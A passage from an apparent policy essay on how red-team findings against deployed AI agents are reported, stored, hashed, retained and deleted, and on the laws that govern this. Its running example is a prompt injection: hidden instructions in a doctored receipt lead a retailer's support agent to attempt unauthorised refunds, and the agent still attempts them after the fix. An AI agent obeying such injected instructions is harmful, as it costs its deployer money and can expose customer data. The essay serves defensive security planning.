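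The rules don't mention AI agents, but they apply to hardware and software products, which seem to include packaged agent software. A prompt injection less clearly counts as a "security vulnerability", especially if it works only some of the time and the flaw is in the model's behaviour. If it does count, a Chinese company selling support agents would have to tell both the ministry and the model developer about the refund finding. A retailer that merely runs the agent on its network would have to fix the vulnerability promptly, but the duty to report within two days falls on the product's maker.

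The rules also forbid anyone from giving undisclosed vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. A Chinese testing company could therefore tell an American developer about a weakness in the developer's own model, but it probably couldn't send the report to a foreign coordination centre or warn foreign deployers. If several governments adopted similar rules, an international centre of the kind Longpre and colleagues proposed would receive only part of the evidence.

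The Log4j case shows that the ministry takes being told promptly about vulnerabilities seriously. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, and followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by reporting it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the component. The following month the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly told the ministry as well.

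### The danger of an official store

Mandatory reporting creates another large collection of flaws, held by governments instead of vendors. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the draft European rules. They warned that many government agencies would gain access to a running list of unrepaired flaws, which attackers would want to steal and some governments might use for surveillance. They also feared that manufacturers would rush to send notifications when they should be working on a fix.

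Governments can fail to protect this kind of information. In January 2024, intruders broke into an online tool that the American agency CISA used to collect security assessments from chemical plants. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken any data, but it warned the plants that the intruders might have had access to it. A conventional security assessment describes a site's weak points, much as a red-team finding describes an agent's.

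Evidence from China gives some support to the fear of government misuse. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council by Cary and Del Rosso, found that the ministry's database shares information with other state bodies, including one tied to China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rules had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. It's hard to prove that any particular attack began with a mandatory report, since those hackers also find flaws themselves.

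The final European law, which is narrower than the draft the experts criticised, answers much of this objection. It covers only flaws that attackers already use, so a thief would find less that no attacker already knew. Early notifications describe the flaw and the exploit in general terms and can leave out a working payload. A national team can delay sharing a report for security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first receives only a bare outline.

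The objection is stronger for AI agents if reporting starts before exploitation, as in China. The number of unrepaired flaws in a store equals the number that arrive each day multiplied by the average number of days they stay unrepaired. With 1,000 reports a year and an average repair time of 30 days, the store would hold about 82 unrepaired flaws. If a payload stayed useful for six months, until a developer released a more resistant model, the store would hold about 500. The second figure is probably closer for prompt injections, since a payload can stay useful after the deployer's fix.

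Automated testing could also overwhelm the authority. At the invented rate used earlier, 1,040 findings a year for one retailer, a vendor with 200 similar customers would produce 208,000 a year. An official who received all of them would hold a more dangerous collection than any single vendor does, and would have little idea which reports mattered.

An authority could avoid most of this by collecting descriptions of patterns instead of individual findings. If it learned that one kind of hidden instruction had worked on nine of 12 agents using a certain model, it could question the developer, and a thief could do very little with the same information. But the authority couldn't check the claim without the payload or a test of its own, and a developer that disputed the result could ask for the evidence. Someone would then have to share the payload, most sensibly with the developer, whose engineers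 need it to fix the problem.

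## What custody rules would suit findings against deployed agents?

A deployer can set conditions on that kind of sharing, and on storage and deletion, when it chooses a platform. The closest guidance is OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026, which covers simple chatbots and agents that call tools. According to Help Net Security, buyers should expect specific answers on how long the vendor keeps data, how it isolates sensitive prompts and outputs, who has access, and whether outside model providers receive customer data. But a vendor that keeps payloads for ten years could still give a specific answer about retention, so the buyer needs to know what period to insist on.

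The German testing firm usd (2026), which sells tests by human experts, calls the guide solid but rather general in places and thinks it gives automated tools too much prominence. The firm also objects to the guide's division between simple and advanced systems, since a "simple" chatbot may have access to sensitive data and internal software. A retailer that thought of its refund agent as a chatbot might therefore ask too little about where the findings go.

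NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* concerns conventional security tests, but its advice on test data is useful. It recommends that, before a test starts, the customer and the testers agree how the testers will store and transmit data, what they may keep afterwards and what they must remove. NIST also warns that testing from an outside location exposes the traffic to eavesdroppers, who could learn about the weaknesses the test finds. In 2026, thieves at the inference providers were in a position to do much the same thing.

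However, the guide assumes a team of people hired for one engagement, and it predates attacker models that reuse a payload from one customer's test against another customer. NIST also expects testers to remove the data when the engagement ends, but a platform that tests an agent every week never reaches that point.

NIST has begun work on agents, but in March 2026 it was still collecting comments. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), almost all respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, wanted NIST to add agent-specific material to its existing frameworks instead of writing a new one. That approach could work well for custody, since the 2008 advice mostly needs additions about model hosts and reuse.

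The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a specification for AI red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which entered their work programme in April 2025. It will mainly cover terminology, attack vectors and methods for planning and running tests. Part 2 of the same series, already published, promotes standard test records that support audits, so companies that follow it will have more records to protect.

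The rules below are proposals, although several borrow from this guidance or from the bounty platforms.

### Keeping payloads away from the vendor

The most thorough option is to run the whole test inside the customer's network. The vendor sends its software and new attacks as updates, and the customer installs them on its own machines. Models hosted by the customer write and grade the attacks, so no results have to go back to the vendor. Promptfoo's on-premises edition can work this way, and its customers can also host their own links to shared reports.

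Keeping the findings from the vendor is expensive for the customer, who needs hardware that can run a capable attacker model and staff to manage the arrangement. It therefore suits a bank better than a small retailer. Because the vendor can't see the results, it also can't notice that the same hidden text works against 11 companies.

A cheaper arrangement divides the finding between the vendor and the customer. The vendor's platform runs and grades the test, writes the payload and trace to storage that the customer owns, and keeps only a summary. The vendor's login should be able to add files to that storage but not read them. Otherwise, someone who stole the login could misuse it, as a thief did at Uber.

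The summary can also help a thief, for example by revealing that uploaded receipts can trigger refunds and that no code checks the receipts. Free-text descriptions tend to quote the attack. The vendor could limit summaries to fixed fields, such as attack type, severity and success rate, and store the list that links each summary to a customer in a separate system.

This makes support harder, because the vendor's engineers can't investigate a wrong verdict until the customer sends them the trace. The payload also still passes through the vendor's hosted attacker and grader during the test, but the vendor holds it for minutes instead of years.

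### Encryption and test credentials

If the vendor has to store payloads, the customer can hold the keys. The platform encrypts each finding with a new key, sends that key to the customer's key service to be encrypted under a master key, and stores the encrypted finding and the encrypted key. To open the finding, the platform has to send the encrypted key back to the customer's service for decryption, and the customer can log or refuse the request. Someone who copies the vendor's database gets unreadable files. Destroying the master key makes every copy unreadable, as at Intigriti, but here the customer controls the key.

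Encryption protects a stored finding much better than one in use, because a hosted grader model needs the attack and the agent's reply as readable text. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist but are generally too slow for large models. Some hosts offer processors that decrypt data only inside a protected area, which keeps out most intruders and the host's own staff. The customer then has to trust the chip maker and the host's set-up.

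Giving the vendor's software standing permission to request any key would undo much of the benefit, because a thief who controlled that software could request any key too. The customer should therefore grant access for one test or one support request at a time. This makes the platform depend on the customer's key service, and the customer will lose its findings if it loses its master key.

Test credentials are easier to protect because they can expire. NIST recommends that organisations create a separate account for each tester and disable or delete it when the test ends. The retailer could create a shopper account with invented orders and issue a login that expires soon after each run. If the platform tests for two hours a week, a thief who broke in at a random moment would find a working login about 1.2% of the time.

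Short-lived logins can interrupt long tests, but the retailer should issue each login itself, because an intruder could misuse any power the platform had to renew them. Giving the test account fewer permissions than a real shopper has would hide flaws, so the retailer could keep the permissions realistic and have its payment system send refunds on invented orders to a dummy account.

### Proving a date without revealing the finding

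A company may later need to prove that it had recorded a flaw by a certain date. It can do this without showing anyone the finding by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file or create two files with the same code. The formula is:

c = H(r ‖ m)

Here m is the finding in a fixed format, r is a long random number called a salt, ‖ joins the two end to end, H is a hash function such as SHA3-256, and c is the published code. To prove the date, the company reveals m and r so that anyone can recompute c.

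The salt stops outsiders from guessing a summary from its hash. Suppose a platform's summaries follow a template with 20 attack types, 50 model versions, 4 severity levels and 365 possible dates. That allows 20 × 50 × 4 × 365 = 1,460,000 different summaries, and an ordinary computer could hash all of them in seconds to find the one that matches. With a secret 256-bit salt, the guesser would also have to try 2²⁵⁶ salts.

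Anthropic used hashes like this in 2026 for conventional software flaws that its models had found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published in April, includes SHA-3 hashes of reports and exploits that the team couldn't yet release. One was for a flaw in unnamed software that runs virtual machines. The team promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software.

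A public ledger followed, and by 2 November it listed 7,349 hashes. Anthropic reveals each entry in stages (Anthropic, 2026). An entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, then names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists the fields that go into each hash, and a random salt isn't among them. The omission probably does little harm, because the fields include detailed technical descriptions that an outsider would struggle to guess word for word. An automated red-team summary is much easier to guess, so its hash needs to include a salt.

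Carlini and colleagues point out that these hashes reveal nothing about what a file contains, and the file could be empty. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date it computed the hash. A hash also cannot force its owner to publish on time. About three weeks after the launch, Garrity found in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic had not revealed ten findings that were past its 90-day limit. Garrity also found the policy's mix of deadlines and extensions confusing.

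An outside timestamp would make the date more convincing. IETF's *VTL* (2026), an individual's draft and not an adopted internet standard, describes a company that hashes its shipment data in batches and sends the result to a timestamp authority, which certifies the date. If a customer later disputes a shipment, the company reveals only the batches concerned. A retailer could use such a service privately, whereas a public ledger would show how many findings it had.

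The formula needs one change for red-team findings. If the retailer hashed the whole finding as one file and later deleted the payload, it could never recompute the code. Hashing the parts separately avoids this:

h₁ = H(r₁ ‖ payload)

h₂ = H(r₂ ‖ trace)

c = H(r₃ ‖ h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ summary)

The retailer can then delete the payload and trace, keep h₁ and h₂, and still prove when the summary existed. Anthropic does something similar by putting a hash of the working exploit in the file instead of the exploit itself. If the retailer also keeps r₁, it can check whether a file found on a criminal forum is an exact copy of its payload. Even then, it can no longer prove to a court what the payload contained.

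### Deleting payloads without losing the ability to retest

Deleting payloads after repair limits what a thief can take, but the retailer needs them to check that the fix still works. OWASP's criteria recommend logs that allow an exact replay of a multi-step attack, according to Help Net Security. Auditors also want records, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, which concerns model developers, includes repair schedules, past reports and supporting evidence in an audit.

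An engineer who retests the agent needs the payload, someone checking the grader's verdict needs the trace, and an auditor can usually work from a summary of what the test found, who reviewed it and what the company did about it. The payload, trace and summary can therefore have separate deletion dates.

The exact payload may also be less useful for retesting than it seems. In the *BrowseSafe++* experiments, recorded injections rarely worked when reused word for word, but revised versions often succeeded. A good retest therefore includes new variants, which an attacker model can write from the summary. The original is still worth running because the retailer knows how often it used to work. If its success rate were still 30%, nine failures in a row would happen only about 4% of the time (0.7⁹). Ruling out a 5% success rate with similar confidence takes 59 consecutive failures.

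The table proposes a period for each record.

| Record | Vendor's copy | Deployer's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Delete 7 days after a person confirms the verdict, and within 30 days of the test in any case | Delete 90 days after the test, or once the fix passes a retest if that is later |
| Payload | Delete within 30 days of the test | Delete once two model updates in a row resist it, and review each year whether to keep it |
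| Summary | Delete when the contract ends | Delete three years after the fix |

If the retailer wants the vendor to rerun an old payload, it can send the payload back for the day. A lawsuit, or a realistic threat of one, should pause deletion of any relevant records.

The exact retention periods are judgement calls, but almost any short limit would greatly reduce the number of payloads a vendor holds. At 20 findings a week, a vendor that kept payloads for ten years would hold about 10,400 from the retailer alone, compared with about 86 under a 30-day limit.

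Those 86 are the freshest and therefore the most valuable, and a thief who stays inside the vendor's systems for months can copy each payload before its deletion date. Deletion works better against a thief who breaks in once and takes everything, and it protects customers who have been slow to move to a new model. It is a useful second defence for a vendor that also protects its new findings well.

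### Proposed contract terms

A vendor could meet every deletion date and still copy a payload into its attack library on the first day, so the contract has to cover use as well as deletion. It could forbid the vendor from using a customer's payloads or traces to test or protect anyone else. The clause should name training, retrieval, written rules and classifiers, because a promise about training alone would still allow the other methods. The contract could still let the vendor publish counts of attack types if nobody could reconstruct an attack from them.

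Much of the harm from this clause would fall on other customers. If the retailer's receipt also worked against a clinic's agent, the vendor would know of an attack that threatened patients' records but couldn't test the clinic for it. The clause is also hard to enforce, since customers can't inspect the library. The vendor could offer a discount to customers who agree to share their payloads. It could also record the source of every attack in its library so that an outside auditor could check a sample.

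If the vendor is sold, customers should have 30 days to export and delete their findings before the new owner's staff can read them. Prospective buyers shouldn't see payloads at all. If the new owner develops models, it should permanently keep its model and sales teams away from the findings. Sellers may reply that they can't reveal a deal before signing it, and that inviting customers to leave could ruin the sale. Starting the 30 days at the public announcement would keep the deal secret until then, but customers leaving could still ruin the sale. These rules also can't stop an engineer who moves from the testing team to the model team from using attacks they remember.

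The vendor could promise to warn a customer within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting a breach of the customer's findings or credentials, even if no personal data is involved. A second notice within 72 hours would list the findings affected. The vendor should require the same of its subprocessors, since news of a breach could otherwise take weeks to reach the customer. These periods match the EU's deadlines for reporting exploited product flaws.

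On the first day, though, a vendor rarely knows what an intruder took. A false alarm could lead 200 companies to switch off working agents, and after a few false alarms they might start to ignore the warnings. The first notice could ask customers only to revoke their test logins, which would disrupt their work very little. Any decision about shutting down agents could wait until the second notice.

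The last clause would let the vendor warn a model developer when the same attack works against at least three customers' agents. Before sending the warning, the vendor would remove names, system prompts and tool details, and give the customers five working days to point out anything that still identified them. The developer could use the report only to fix the problem. Some developers already have a channel for such reports. Anthropic, for example, has a public form for reporting security flaws in addition to its bounties.

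A retailer could reasonably refuse this clause. It paid for a private test, the report creates another copy of the payload, and the developer may guess which company's agent failed. Rebuilding the attack on a dummy agent would remove most of the identifying details, but the developer would still receive a working attack. The clause still seems worth having, because without it the developer may never hear of the flaw.

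### The refund finding from discovery to deletion

Suppose the retailer is too small to run its own platform and applies these rules to a hosted one. Before the test, the retailer approves the companies that will host the attacker and grader models, and creates a shopper account with invented orders.

On 3 March the platform finds that the doctored receipt produces a refund in 6 of 20 runs. It then removes any passwords from the trace and writes the payload and trace to the retailer's storage. It encrypts its own temporary copies with the retailer's key and sends the hash to a timestamp authority. The test login expires within the hour.

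The next day, a retailer employee reads the trace and confirms the refund. The ticket for the engineers links to the payload instead of including its text, so the issue tracker won't keep a copy after the retailer deletes the original.

On 10 March the engineers put the return rule into the refund tool, and the retailer lends the payload back to the platform for a retest. A rule in code hardly needs 59 runs, but the runs also test whether the agent still follows the instructions injected in the receipt. No late refund goes through, but in 17 of the runs the agent still attempts one and the tool rejects it. The summary therefore records that the tool now blocks the refund and that the injection still works.

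The vendor deletes its trace on 11 March. It then notices that the same method works against other customers' agents and rebuilds the attack on a dummy shop. It tells those customers on 16 March, sends the dummy version to the model developer on 23 March, and deletes its payload on 2 April.

The retailer deletes its own trace on 1 June. The developer releases new versions of the model in August and November, and the retailer tests each one with the original receipt and a set of new variants. If the agent ignores them all, the retailer deletes the payload in November and keeps the summary until March, three years after the fix.

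If a shopper complained in September that the agent had leaked an address, and threatened to sue, the retailer's lawyers would stop the November deletion. The retailer would already have deleted the trace on a routine schedule set before the complaint, so it would have to rely on the dated summary and the payload. The summary's line about the injection could hurt the retailer in court, but it also gives the retailer's engineers a reason to restrict the agent's access to addresses before anyone is harmed.

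### What the rules would have changed in earlier cases

None of the earlier thefts is known to have involved red-team findings, so the table applies each rule to the nearest equivalent, such as a customer's stored keys or a company's bug reports.

| Rule | Would probably have prevented | Would have limited | Would have left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the whole test in the customer's network | Braintrust's loss of customers' keys | Thefts at the inference providers, unless the agent's own model also ran there | F5, Mozilla and Microsoft, which lost records from their own systems |
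| Keep payloads with the customer and summaries with the vendor | None | HackerOne in 2019, since the exposed account would have shown only summaries | Uber, whose supplier needed to read the data |
| Encrypt under the customer's keys | None | Notion's stolen transcripts, if the thief had only the stored files | HackerOne in 2022, and the inference providers |
| Use short-lived logins | The break-ins that followed the theft of Cursor's traces | Braintrust | HackerOne in 2022 |
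| Publish a salted hash | None | None | All the thefts |
| Set deletion dates | None | Cursor, whose stolen logs were mostly from 2025 | HackerOne in 2022, and the inference providers |
| Restrict reuse and protect findings in a sale | None | The disputes over HackerOne's agents and Promptfoo's sale | All the thefts |
| Warn customers within 24 hours | None | Notion's wait of up to 16 days | The inference providers, which hadn't noticed the thefts |
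| Warn the model developer | None | None | All the thefts |

Cursor would have benefited most from these rules. A 90-day limit on traces would have removed nearly all the 2025 logs before the autumn of 2026, and expired credentials in any remaining logs would have been useless to the thief.

The rules do much less to stop dishonest staff. A customer that approved access to each report separately would probably still have approved the HackerOne employee's requests. Theft of live traffic is also hard to prevent while a hosted model grades the attacks. Only local grading would keep the grading requests off an outside host, though protected processors might limit what an intruder on that host could read.

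Moving payloads to the customer also makes the customer's security more important. A reused password, like the one that exposed Mozilla's bug reports, could expose the retailer's payload archive. The retailer should require a second login factor for the archive, limit access to the few people who retest the agent, and keep the payloads on a different system from the agent's credentials.
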